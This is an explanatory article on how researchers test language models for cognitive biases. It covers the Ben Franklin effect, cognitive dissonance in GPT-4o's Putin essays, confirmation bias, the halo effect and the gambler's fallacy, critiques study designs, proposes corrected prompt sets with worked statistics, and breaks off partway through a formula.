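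Mixing prompts where the model lends with prompts where it borrows could produce the reported numbers without any Ben Franklin effect. Suppose a model raises its rating 60% of the time when nothing relevant has happened, 60% of the time after lending a pen, and every time after borrowing one, so that doing a favour makes no difference to how often it raises its rating. If half the prompts have the model lend and half have it borrow, the overall bias rate is (60 + 100)/2 = 80%, close to what CogMir reports for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus.

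CogMir's definition, like Franklin's maxim, concerns willingness to do the same person another favour, but the prompts ask only about liking. A test of the definition would have to add a second request, such as the competitor asking to see the model's notes, and record whether the model agrees.

### What a score of 66% to 90% means

Liu and colleagues set the starting level of liking at random between 1 and 10 and asked for a new rating between 1 and 11. They do not specify how large a change counts as the effect. The calculations below assume that any rise counts and that each starting level is equally likely.

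Take a model that ignores the prompt and picks a number from 1 to 11 at random. From a starting level of s, there are 11 − s higher answers out of 11. Averaging over the ten starting levels gives

P(rise) = (10 + 9 + … + 1) / (10 × 11) = 55/110 = 50%

A model that always gives the same answer can score much higher. If that answer is 8, its rating rises whenever the starting level is between 1 and 7, which is 70% of the time. In general, a model that always answers c scores (c − 1)/10.

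| Answering habit, regardless of any favour | Bias rate |
|---|---|
| Repeats the starting level | 0% |
| Picks 1 to 11 at random | 50% |
| Always answers 8 | 70% |
| Always answers 9 | 80% |
| Always answers 10 | 90% |
| Adds one to the starting level | 100% |

The reported scores are well above 50%, so random answering doesn't explain them well. But almost all of them fall within the range a model would get by always answering 8, 9 or 10, as an agreeable chat model might. Mixtral 8x7B, at 66.0%, scored lower than a model that always answers 8 would.

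The result also depends on what is assumed to count as the effect. If only a rise of two points or more counted, random answers would score 41% and always answering 8 would score 60%. A tester should fix the rule in advance and report it.

CogMir has a control group, but Liu and colleagues report only one rate for each model and no separate figures for that group. Even a low rate in the control group would not show that helping caused the change, because with no event in the prompt the natural answer is to repeat the starting level. The control prompt therefore needs an event that involves the same people and objects but no help.

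Both groups should also use the same starting levels, because these determine how much room there is for a rise. Almost every answer counts as a rise from 1, but only an answer of 11 does from 10. A model that always answers 8 therefore moves up seven points from a starting level of 1 and only one point from 7. This could be mistaken for dissonance, which also predicts a larger rise when the model starts out disliking the other person, because the favour then needs more justification. A real dissonance effect would appear as a difference between the favour and control groups that is larger at low starting levels.

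### A corrected set of prompts

The following set keeps CogMir's scene and changes one sentence between conditions. The shared text could read:

"You are waiting for a job interview. Another candidate, Sam, is a stranger to you and is applying for the same post. On a scale from 1 (strong dislike) to 11 (strong liking), your liking for Sam is [level]. [Event.] On the same scale, how much do you like Sam now? The number may be lower, the same or higher. Reply with the number only."

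| Condition | Event |
|---|---|
| Favour done | Sam asks to borrow a pen, and you lend Sam your spare one. |
| Favour received | You ask to borrow a pen, and Sam lends you a spare one. |
| No favour | You and Sam each take out a pen and fill in a form. |
| Request only | Sam asks you for a pen, but another candidate lends Sam one first. |

In both favour conditions, the person who needs the pen asks for it. This matters because participants in a 1974 experiment by Broll and colleagues liked a helper less when they had requested the help than when the helper had offered it. If Sam asked for one favour but volunteered the other, the comparison would mix the direction of the favour with whether the help was requested or offered.

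Starting levels from 3 to 9 leave room to move up or down, and every level should appear equally often in every condition. The tester also needs many scenes besides lending a pen, such as sharing notes or watching someone's bag, each written in all four versions. A separate question can check whether the model correctly identifies who helped whom. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, a replication of an experiment on people, asked how big the favour was and how much the helper gave up to do it. The same questions would show whether a model rates lending a pen as a favour at all.

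The tester can then compute two bias scores:

Ben Franklin score = (mean after favour done − mean after no favour) / 10

gratitude score = (mean after favour received − mean after no favour) / 10

Suppose the mean ratings are 6.4 after no favour, 6.8 after the request only, 6.9 after the favour done and 8.1 after the favour received. The gratitude score is then 0.17 and the Ben Franklin score is 0.05. Of the Ben Franklin score, 0.04 already appears when Sam asks and somebody else helps, and only 0.01 depends on the model having done the favour, so the model is responding mainly to the request or to the friendly scene.

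| Favour done, compared with no favour | Favour received, compared with no favour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | No difference | Ben Franklin effect, or a response to Sam's request |
| Higher | Higher | Both effects, or a response to any friendly exchange |
| No difference | Higher | Gratitude only |
| No difference | No difference | No effect of favours in either direction |

The request-only condition helps interpret the two ambiguous rows. If liking rises as much after the request alone as after the model does the favour, the results no longer support a Ben Franklin effect.

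Detecting a small difference between conditions requires many answers. If ratings within each condition have a standard deviation of 2, then 100 independent answers per condition give a standard error of 2 × √(2/100) = 0.28 for the difference between the two means. A difference of 0.5 points is then less than two standard errors from zero. With 500 independent answers per condition, the standard error falls to 0.13. Asking about one scene 500 times isn't enough, because the result might be peculiar to that scene.

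The human baseline needs the same care because the tasks differ. Jecker and Landy's students gave up real money to a man who, as Effectiviology notes, behaved in a slightly unlikeable way, while a model that reads about lending a pen gives up nothing. The model's score could fall below the human effect because the favour was trivial, or exceed it because the model rates everyone generously. A fairer comparison would also give the corrected prompts to human volunteers.

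These prompts all state that the model lent the pen, whereas Jecker and Landy's students could refuse. To add a choice, the tester can first ask whether the model lends the pen and then ask for the rating. Refusals should stay in the analysis. If the model agrees only when it already likes Sam, dropping them would create a difference between the groups even if lending had no effect. In a comparison condition, an interviewer would order the model to lend the pen. Dissonance theory predicts a smaller rise in the rating there, because the order already explains the act.

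### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The closest test of the mechanism behind the Ben Franklin effect used essays instead of favours. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would change its rating of Vladimir Putin after writing about him. The study borrowed a procedure from research on people called induced compliance, in which participants argue for a position they may not hold and then report their own view. People's views tend to shift towards the position they argued, mainly when they believe they chose to argue it.

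In the first of the two experiments, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution as a control, each about 600 words long. The prompt for the political essays said that the model could "freely choose" a side but that the researchers already had enough of one kind and needed the other. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision from 1 to 7. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no answer could influence the next.

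Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings and expressed the result in standard deviations from the overall average. The mean was 1.04 after favourable essays, −1.03 after hostile ones and 0.00 after the control essay. On the original scale, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher and his impact on Russia two points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write a hostile one. Essays on Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi gave the same pattern.

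The shift alone has a simple explanation, which Lehr and colleagues call a context window effect. The context window is all the text a model can draw on when it produces the next word, and it still contained the essay when GPT-4o gave its ratings. A model that has just produced 600 words of praise is likely to continue in the same tone. The researchers therefore also varied whether GPT-4o had a choice in their second experiment, which had 900 conversations. Half the prompts offered a free choice and half gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They had predicted that this would make no difference to a machine.

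It did make a difference. Subtracting the matching control mean from each of the reported means gives these shifts, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered | Apparent free choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The shift was about a third larger in both directions when the model appeared to have a choice. About three quarters of this larger shift occurred even without a choice, whereas people usually change little when ordered to do something. Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain the shift that occurred without choice. They attribute the increase with choice to something like the human drive for consistency, and argue that the model has a "functional analog" of a sense of self. They do not conclude that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

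The researchers also considered whether choice had an effect only because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when given a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 political essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. This is evidence against that explanation, although Claude's four ratings may have missed some differences between the essays.

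Lehr and colleagues also describe the effects as much larger than those in people, but their measure makes this hard to judge. They use Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In a human experiment, that deviation includes variation in people's opinions of Putin. Here it comes from repeated answers by one model, which vary less. A 1.5-point difference gives a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 1.5, and a d of 3 if it is 0.5. A large d can therefore mean that the model answers consistently across conversations, rather than that it changed its rating more than a person would.

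### The dispute over who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to both halves of this interpretation. They point out that everything a model produces depends on the text in its context window, so an effect of choice is also a context window effect, and the two are not rival hypotheses. Small changes of wording often alter a model's answers in ways that nobody would attribute to a self. In their view, the experiments do not show that the word "choose" is any different.

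Cummins and colleagues also object that the effect does not depend on who wrote the essay. Dissonance requires the model to treat the essay as its own act, so an essay by somebody else should not have the same effect. They repeated the first experiment three times, once in the chat interface and twice through OpenAI's programming interface. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user supplied it. In every version, the ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

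This is good evidence that writing the essay is not necessary for the shift, and it fits the finding that a large part of the effect appeared under orders. It does not explain why choice increased the shift, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first experiment, which had no ordered condition. The general point about wording is harder to answer, because the free-choice prompt and the order differ in politeness, in the reason they give and in how often they repeat the required side, as well as in whether they offer a choice.

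In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as a person, since they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that the results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they argue invalidate the evidence against them.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. If a model learned from human writing that people who choose a side usually believe in it, it could reproduce the effect of choice through ordinary prediction. Lehr and colleagues would call that mimicry of human consistency, and Cummins and colleagues would call it sensitivity to context. Information about choice could also support a sensible inference. In the Castro experiment, readers were supposed to discount essays whose writers had no choice of side. A model that treats the earlier part of a conversation as evidence of the speaker's opinion should likewise give more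 weight to an essay the speaker chose to write.

An experiment with four conditions would show whether the model's own act matters. GPT-4o would either write the essay or read one by a student, and the writer would either choose which side to argue or be told. Suppose choice adds 0.29 standard deviations when GPT-4o writes the essay. If it adds about as much when the student writes it, the model is using choice as a clue to the writer's sincerity, whoever the writer is. If it adds nothing for the student's essay, the effect depends on the model's own role in the conversation, as Lehr and colleagues' interpretation requires.

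GPT-4o rated the subject of the essay, not the person who asked for it, so neither result would establish a Ben Franklin effect. The procedure suggests a better test than the borrowed pen. A user called Sam could ask the model to shorten a cover letter, and the model would do so before rating Sam. The control conversation would contain the same letter, request and shortened version, but would name another assistant as the one who shortened it. The text about Sam would then be almost identical in both conditions, so tone, gratitude or the request could not easily explain a higher rating after the model's own work.

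## Testing a model for confirmation bias and the halo effect

Confirmation bias and the halo effect are the other two biases that Liu and colleagues counted as pro-social and measured with a single survey question each. Nearly every model scored high on both. Neither question closely matches the human experiments, and later studies have found better ways to test both biases.

### Seeking, weighing and remembering evidence

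*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of research on people, applies the term to both seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects. CogMir's definition also includes remembering evidence in this way. A doctor who suspects pneumonia might order only tests that could support the diagnosis, read an unclear X-ray as support for it, or later forget a symptom that did not fit. People can make any one of these mistakes without the others, so a test for one provides little evidence about the others.

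In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason ran the classic test of how people seek evidence, which *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises and adapts for language models. Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6, told them that these fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only six people got it right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually.

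If someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tests a compatible triple such as 8-10-12, they get a yes, but many other rules would give the same answer. If they test an incompatible triple such as 1-2-3, the yes they get proves the guess wrong. Wason found that people whose first announced rule was correct had made 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, compared with only 0.24 for people whose first announced rule was wrong.

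The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later objected that testing examples that fit a guess is not always a mistake. If the hidden rule were "increasing even numbers below 10" and the guess were "increasing even numbers", then 8-10-12 would fit the guess but get a no, refuting the guess. In Wason's task, examples that fit the guess fail to expose a wrong one because the true rule is broader than most people's guesses. Before calling the strategy a bias, a tester therefore has to consider how broad the hidden rules are and what the participant could know about them.

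### CogMir's $1,000 cup

In CogMir's question about the water cup, the survey prompt tells the model that it thinks the cup is worth $1,000. A researcher then asks which of two offers, $50 or $250, is the price to pay. The biased answer is $250, which is closer to the stated belief. The question does not involve any search for evidence.

Several other things could explain the choice of $250. Liu and colleagues describe the model as "anchored" to the high price, but anchoring is a different bias and does not require believing the number. The model may also be following instructions, since the prompt assigns it the opinion that the cup is worth $1,000, and $250 is closer to that than $50 is. Finally, "offers to buy this" could mean bids from buyers, and a seller would prefer the higher bid whatever the cup was worth.

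The obvious control condition leaves out the stated belief. If the model still chooses $250 in 95% of cases, the belief has almost no effect and the score reflects the item or the wording. If it switches to $50, the belief matters, but the tester still doesn't know why. Further versions can separate the explanations, as in this example with invented figures:

| What the prompt includes | Share choosing $250 |
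|---|---|
| No valuation | 15% |
| The cup's stock number is 1,000 | 60% |
| The researcher thinks the cup is worth $1,000 | 93% |
| The model thinks the cup is worth $1,000 | 95% |

The stated belief raises the share by 80 percentage points, from 15% to 95%. But a meaningless number accounts for 45 of these points, and anyone's opinion, even the researcher's, adds another 33. Only 2 points depend on the belief being the model's own. CogMir includes a second prompt in which the researcher says "I think it is worth" $1,000, but the published rates come from the survey version. The tester should also swap the order of the offers, since $250 is option B in both of CogMir's sample prompts.

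Even a large effect of the model's own belief would show only that the model answers consistently with an opinion it was assigned. To test for confirmation bias, the tester could let the model choose one of two price lists to consult before answering, such as recent sales of designer cups or prices at a supermarket. The tester would then measure how much more often the model picks the designer list after being told that it values the cup at $1,000.

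### Letting a model choose its own evidence

Jhaveri and colleagues tested this kind of choice with a version of Wason's task. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all three are odd". It then states a guess, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit the rule, up to 45 times. Each starting set fits four rules, any of which could be the hidden one, so the model can't solve the task from the first example. A program version of each guess checks whether the next three numbers fit that guess. The test set contains 80 games for each model.

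The experiment covered eleven set-ups built from eight models, because three Qwen3 models played both with and without written-out reasoning. In all eleven, the models proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The table gives results for seven set-ups, first with the ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction to "think in opposites", which tells the model to pick one property of its previous proposal and reverse it in the next.

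| Model | Games solved | Incompatible tests per compatible test | Games solved, with "opposites" | Ratio, with "opposites" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
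| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

With the ordinary instructions, the ratios for all eleven set-ups lie between 0.14 and 0.72. These are much closer to the ratio for people whose first announcement was wrong (0.24) than to the ratio for those who were right at once (1.79). The comparison is loose, since Wason used a single rule and the models had to state a guess before every test. But the task has a correct answer and no social content, so the bias that models share with people here is not a social one. This is hard to reconcile with the split that CogMir reports.

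Reasoning helped all three Qwen3 models solve more games but did not reduce their bias, since a smaller share of their tests were incompatible. The models may have chosen more one-sided tests but drawn better conclusions from the answers.

Across the set-ups, a higher ratio went with more games solved, but the ratio is not in itself a measure of good reasoning. A program that proposed random whole numbers would break the guess "all three are odd" seven times out of eight, for a ratio of 7, without any reasoning about the rule. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the share of games solved.

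The added instructions provide better evidence that the choice of tests matters. Besides "think in opposites", Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed a second technique from research on people, in which the model looks for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit (labelled DAX) and one for those that don't (labelled MED). For the set-ups with reasoning, the average share of games solved rose from 42% with the ordinary instructions to 56% with the two techniques. Without reasoning, it stayed at 19%. The ratio cannot explain every gain, though, because QwQ-32B solved nine percentage points more games with "think in opposites" while its ratio hardly changed.

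The tendency also varies with the task, so a result from one task does not show a fixed property of the model. In the number game, Qwen3-32B without reasoning made half as many incompatible tests as compatible ones. In a second game, where the models had to work out which objects switched on a machine and by what rule, it made equal numbers of each.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own proposals, made under the "opposites" instruction. The trained model solved more number games without the instruction and was better at correcting its own mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of problems from AIME 2025, a competition for school students, compared with 33% for the original model. The larger Qwen3-32B improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

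Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, was the newest model in the experiment and the best at the task. Newer models may well solve more of the games, but the Qwen3 results are a reason not to assume that their tests will also be less one-sided.

### Weighing evidence for and against

To test how a model weighs evidence, testers keep the evidence the same and vary only what the model is supposed to believe. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, the model has made a proposal and reads a set of arguments against it. The testers tell the model in the control prompt that it has not yet decided, and in the treatment prompt that it has. The model then chooses how many of the arguments are relevant. It gets a positive bias score if it judges fewer of them relevant in the treatment condition.

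GPT-4o scored 0.00, so on average a decision already made did not lead it to dismiss opposing arguments. Its predecessor GPT-4 had scored 100% on CogMir's cup question. Although the models differ, a gap this large suggests that the two tests measure different things. A positive score would have been hard to interpret, because arguments against a decision may really matter less once it is too late to change it.

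There is a further difficulty with tests of this kind, which is that a believer may have good reason to distrust contrary evidence. Suppose 70% of drug trials are sound and report the truth, while the other 30% are flawed and report a result at random. Someone who is 90% sure that a drug works reads about a trial in which it failed. The probability that this trial is sound is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32

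For a trial in which the drug worked, the same calculation gives 0.63/0.78, or 0.81. A rational reader would therefore rate the second trial as much more trustworthy, even if the two used identical methods. If the reader starts out 50% sure, the calculation gives 0.70 for both trials.

The tester can avoid this problem by giving the model a belief without grounds. The tester could tell the model that a coin toss decided which side it would defend, then ask it to rate two trials that differ only in their result. Any preference for the trial on its own side is then a bias, because a coin toss is not evidence about the drug. Half the prompts should assign the opposite side, in case the model already has a view on drugs.

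Testing memory is harder because a model can reread everything in its context window. Forgetting matters mainly when a model works from its own summary of earlier material, as it may have to on a long task. A tester could give the model ten findings to summarise, five for a claim and five against, and count how many of each the summary includes. If stating a belief about the claim beforehand shifts the balance towards findings that support that belief, the summary is biased.

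### The warm and the cold lecturer

The halo effect concerns judgements of a person or thing rather than of a claim. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) gives the example of judging that a good-looking person has a better personality.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed a little because he was playing two parts, but his face and accent were presumably the same.

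The students did not notice the influence. Those who saw the cold version even believed the reverse, that his irritating features had made them dislike him. The influence could therefore be found only by comparing the two versions, not from the students' explanations of their ratings.

The design also depends on the fact that the students had enough information to judge the accent directly and did not need the lecturer's friendliness as a clue. Without that information, guessing one trait from another can be sensible.

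### Is trusting a friend a halo effect?

In CogMir's halo question, the model must choose between answers A and B, which it initially rates as equally likely. A stranger named Ricky proposes B, then Hazel, the model's "bestie", suggests A. A model that chooses Hazel's answer shows the halo effect.

This test has little in common with the lecturer experiment. Friendship is a relationship rather than a trait of Hazel's, and the model rates no second trait. The model also has no other information to judge by, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's students could see and hear the lecturer. Liu and colleagues say they varied identity, and their list of identities includes a chief surgeon and a senior software engineer, but the sample prompts vary only the name and the relationship.

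Siding with the friend, like following a group, can also be the most accurate choice. People usually know more about a friend's honesty and knowledge than about a stranger's. Suppose the model expects friends to be right 60% of the time and strangers 55%, and that they judge independently. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the friend's answer are

(0.60/0.40) / (0.55/0.45) = 1.23

This is a probability of 55%. The advantage is tiny, but since the model has to answer, the best strategy is to choose the friend's answer every time, which gives a bias rate of 100%.

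Claude 3 Opus scored 4.3%, while five of the other six models scored above 94%. Random answers would score about 50%, so Claude 3 Opus either sided with the stranger almost every time or often gave no answer that counted. Liu and colleagues interpret its low score as the absence of a halo effect, but consistently siding with the stranger would mean the relationship strongly affected its answers, in the opposite direction.

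In the sample prompts, Hazel also speaks last and always recommends A, so a model that favours the first option or the last speaker would look loyal. A better question would make both advisers strangers who were each right on 60% of past questions, and give one of them a beautiful singing voice. The tester would give the voice to each adviser equally often, and vary who speaks first and who recommends which answer. If the model chooses the singer's answer in clearly more than 50% of cases, an irrelevant trait has influenced its judgement of what that person knows.

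### A test built from paired prompts

Malberg and colleagues' test for the halo effect uses pairs of prompts. In both prompts, the model rates one attribute of something on a scale from 1 to 7. The treatment prompt also describes a separate attribute, either favourably or unfavourably.

The following item is invented, but follows their design. A hospital's purchasing manager has to rate how punctually a supplier delivers surgical gloves. In the control prompt, the model reads a short description of the supplier and answers 4. The treatment prompt adds that the supplier has beautifully designed offices, and the model answers 5. Dividing the difference by the larger answer gives the bias score:

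(5 − 4) / 5 = 0.20

In another pair, the added sentence describes the offices as ugly. If the model's rating drops from 4 to 3, the score is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25, which is positive because the rating moved in the direction of the halo. If the rating had risen to 5, as in the first pair, the score would have been −0.20. A model that gave higher ratings to any supplier with a longer description would therefore score +0.20 on the first pair and −0.20 on the second, for an average of zero. If the test used only the favourable version, this preference for longer descriptions would look like a halo effect.

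A single pair is weak evidence about a model, so Malberg and colleagues generated many. For each of 30 biases, they wrote two templates with gaps and had GPT-4o fill the gaps to suit 200 management scenarios covering 25 groups of industries. When a gap appeared in both templates, a program copied the same text into each, so that the two prompts would differ only where intended. They made five versions of the pair for each scenario, which gave 1,000 pairs for each bias and 30,000 in total. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

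They tested 20 models from eight developers on all 30,000 pairs, reversing the order of the answer options in a randomly chosen half. Each model could reason freely before choosing an option, and a second request then extracted its choice. The whole project cost less than $800 in model usage fees, so a small team could afford a test on this scale.

All 20 models had a positive average score for the halo effect:

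| Model | Average halo score |
|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.14 |
| Average of all 20 models | 0.34 |
| Random answers | −0.02 |

An average of 0.34 roughly equals raising a rating from 4 to 6. The low score of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, may not mean it is less biased, since it failed to choose an option in a third of all the tests. Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly above average, although it is from the same generation as Claude 3 Opus, the exception in CogMir. This also suggests Opus's 4.3% was due more to CogMir's question than to a general resistance to the halo effect in Claude 3 models.

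A change in the rating is a bias only if the added information is irrelevant. Office design is almost no evidence of punctuality, but many good qualities go together in business, and a supplier with loyal customers probably does deliver on time. GPT-4o wrote the attributes, so for some pairs a sensible inference may produce a positive bias score. A tester could ask people which attributes they consider informative and recompute the score without the pairs that use them.

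### Varying one irrelevant trait

Several newer studies apply the same method to more realistic judgements, and differ mainly in how irrelevant the added trait is.

Tests with pictures of faces come closest to the original idea of the halo effect, since good looks are poor evidence of character. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) compared how three image-reading models described photographs of people and more attractive versions of the same photos. The models chose between pairs of words such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" in 33 scenarios. Qwen2 described the attractive versions significantly more favourably in 28 scenarios, LLaVA 1.5 in 32 and Pixtral in all 33. For Qwen2, the average for "trustworthy" was 0.78 with the attractive faces and 0.64 with the originals.

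A famous name can have a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated the quality of a business model after reading that a particular person backed it. Ratings were 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the backer was Peter Thiel or Elon Musk than when it was someone unknown. The comparison with an unknown backer rules out a reaction to endorsement in general. But a successful investor's backing is some evidence that a business is sound, so part of the increase may be reasonable.

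*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) had models compare versions of a résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models preferred the other versions, including one that did not mention AI, to the one that was sceptical of it. Candidates whose résumés discussed AI often had an advantage even for jobs where AI hardly matters, such as chef. The models did not simply reward enthusiasm, since a candidate who openly trusted AI did not always do better than one who was familiar with it but neutral.

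Grading is a natural place to look for the halo effect. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old, gave identical pieces of student writing different scores when the description of the student's race, social class or schooling changed. The experiment also shows how close the halo effect is to stereotyping, in which a person's group affects the judgement, rather than a good or bad trait of their own.

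In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two open models graded answers that differed in writing style. Style strongly affected the marks for essays but had little effect in mathematics and programming. This resembles CogMir's herd test, where models were much easier to sway on questions whose answers they could not determine. However, the two graders gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for style to change the marks. Style is also arguably part of an essay's quality.

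*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Sierra Liu, 2026) compared the responses of five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, with results from human studies. In one case, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State, and Liu asked the models to rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. The expert's university had shifted people's ratings by about 1.5 points, and it shifted the ratings of the four models that answered by 0.1 to 0.6 points in the same direction.

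This looks like a much weaker halo, but each condition had only ten answers. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 × √(2/10) = 0.67, larger than any of the four shifts. In another case, about a company sued for discrimination, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay between 1.6 and 3 times as much as an ordinary one. Sierra Liu counts this as a halo effect too, although a halo should lead to milder treatment. The models may have assumed that a prestigious company could afford more.

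### Halos between the parts of a grade

A halo effect can also arise without any added trait. A grader who is impressed by an essay's argument may also give it a higher mark for grammar. But good writers tend to be good at both, so a correlation between the two marks is not enough to show a halo effect.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) deals with this by first using a statistical model to predict each mark from the essay's quality, the grader's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. If a grader who is too generous about an essay's grammar also tends to be too generous about its argument, the residuals for those criteria are correlated. The halo score is the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria, so a score of 0 means that errors on one criterion are, on average, uncorrelated with errors on another.

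Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria. Their halo scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.20, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest score. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli could compare eleven of the models directly with trained human graders:

| Essay set | Models, range | Models, median | The two human graders |
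|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human graders. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested the opposite, but it compared the models' marks for the Brazilian essays with human marks for the English ones. A grader's halo score also depends on which other graders are included in the statistical model. The same human graders had halo scores between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed without the language models, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with them. Sunkavalli therefore regards the comparison with people as unsettled, and halo scores from separate studies should not be compared.

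Part of the models' halo effect came from giving all five marks in one answer, as they did in the main experiment, because each model had already written the earlier marks when it chose the later ones. When Sunkavalli requested each mark separately from six of the cheaper models, the median halo score fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the score fell in five of the six. Asking for several ratings at once may therefore increase the halo effect that a tester is trying to measure.

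## Testing a model for the gambler's fallacy

Liu and colleagues measured four biases with one survey question each. Only the gambler's fallacy fell outside their pro-social group, and six of the seven models scored 0% on it. Their claim that models share people's social biases but not others therefore depends heavily on this one question, which is also the only one of the four with a right answer that can be calculated.

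### The sixth coin flip

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row. Six flips can come out in 64 equally likely ways, and only two of these begin with five heads: HHHHHH and HHHHHT. So

P(tails next, given five heads) = (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/64) = 1/2

After a fair coin lands heads several times in a row, a person who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks the probability of tails on the next flip is above one half. Under the definition in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015), the person's estimate rises with the length of the streak. The hot-hand belief is the opposite expectation, that a streak will continue. It comes from basketball, where teammates and spectators credit a player who keeps scoring with a "hot hand", as *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes. A basketball player may sometimes have a hot hand, but both beliefs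 are wrong for a fair coin.

Doubts about whether a coin is fair can justify expecting a streak of heads to continue, but not the gambler's fallacy of expecting tails. Suppose one coin in 1,000 has two heads. After five heads in a row, the probability of holding such a coin is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999/32), or 3.1%, which raises the chance of another head from 50% to 51.6%.

The usual explanation of the gambler's fallacy is representativeness. People expect even a short stretch of a random sequence to look like the whole, with about as many tails as heads, so after five heads they expect a tail to help restore the balance. Psychologists have used the same idea to explain the hot-hand belief, which is the expectation that a streak will continue. *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (2008) cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that explaining opposite phenomena with one principle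 raises problems. People do hold both beliefs, though. In one experiment, the same participants expected reversals in one sequence and streaks in another, although the two had identical statistical properties. Their beliefs about what produced the sequence seem to matter, since people tend to attribute streaks to skill and frequent alternation to chance. A tester should therefore say clearly whether a device or a person produced the results.

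Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, point to a different source of the fallacy, the way people average their experience. Someone might watch many sets of three flips and note, for each set, what share of the flips after a head were also heads. HHH gives 100%, HHT 50%, THH 100%, and HTH, HTT and THT 0%. TTH and TTT give no figure because no flip follows a head. The average of the six figures is 42%, although the true chance is 50%. The average is too low because every set counts equally, so the two heads that follow a head in HHH count no more than the one tail that follows a head in HTT. Pooling all eight flips that follow a head gives the correct 4/8.

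### Evidence from laboratories and casinos

In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), participants rated sequences that alternated more than expected by chance as more random 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When people make up coin flips, they switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time.

A rating of randomness is only indirect evidence of the fallacy. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses a formula for how random a sequence x looks:

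randomness(x) = log P(x, given a random source) − log P(x, given a non-random source)

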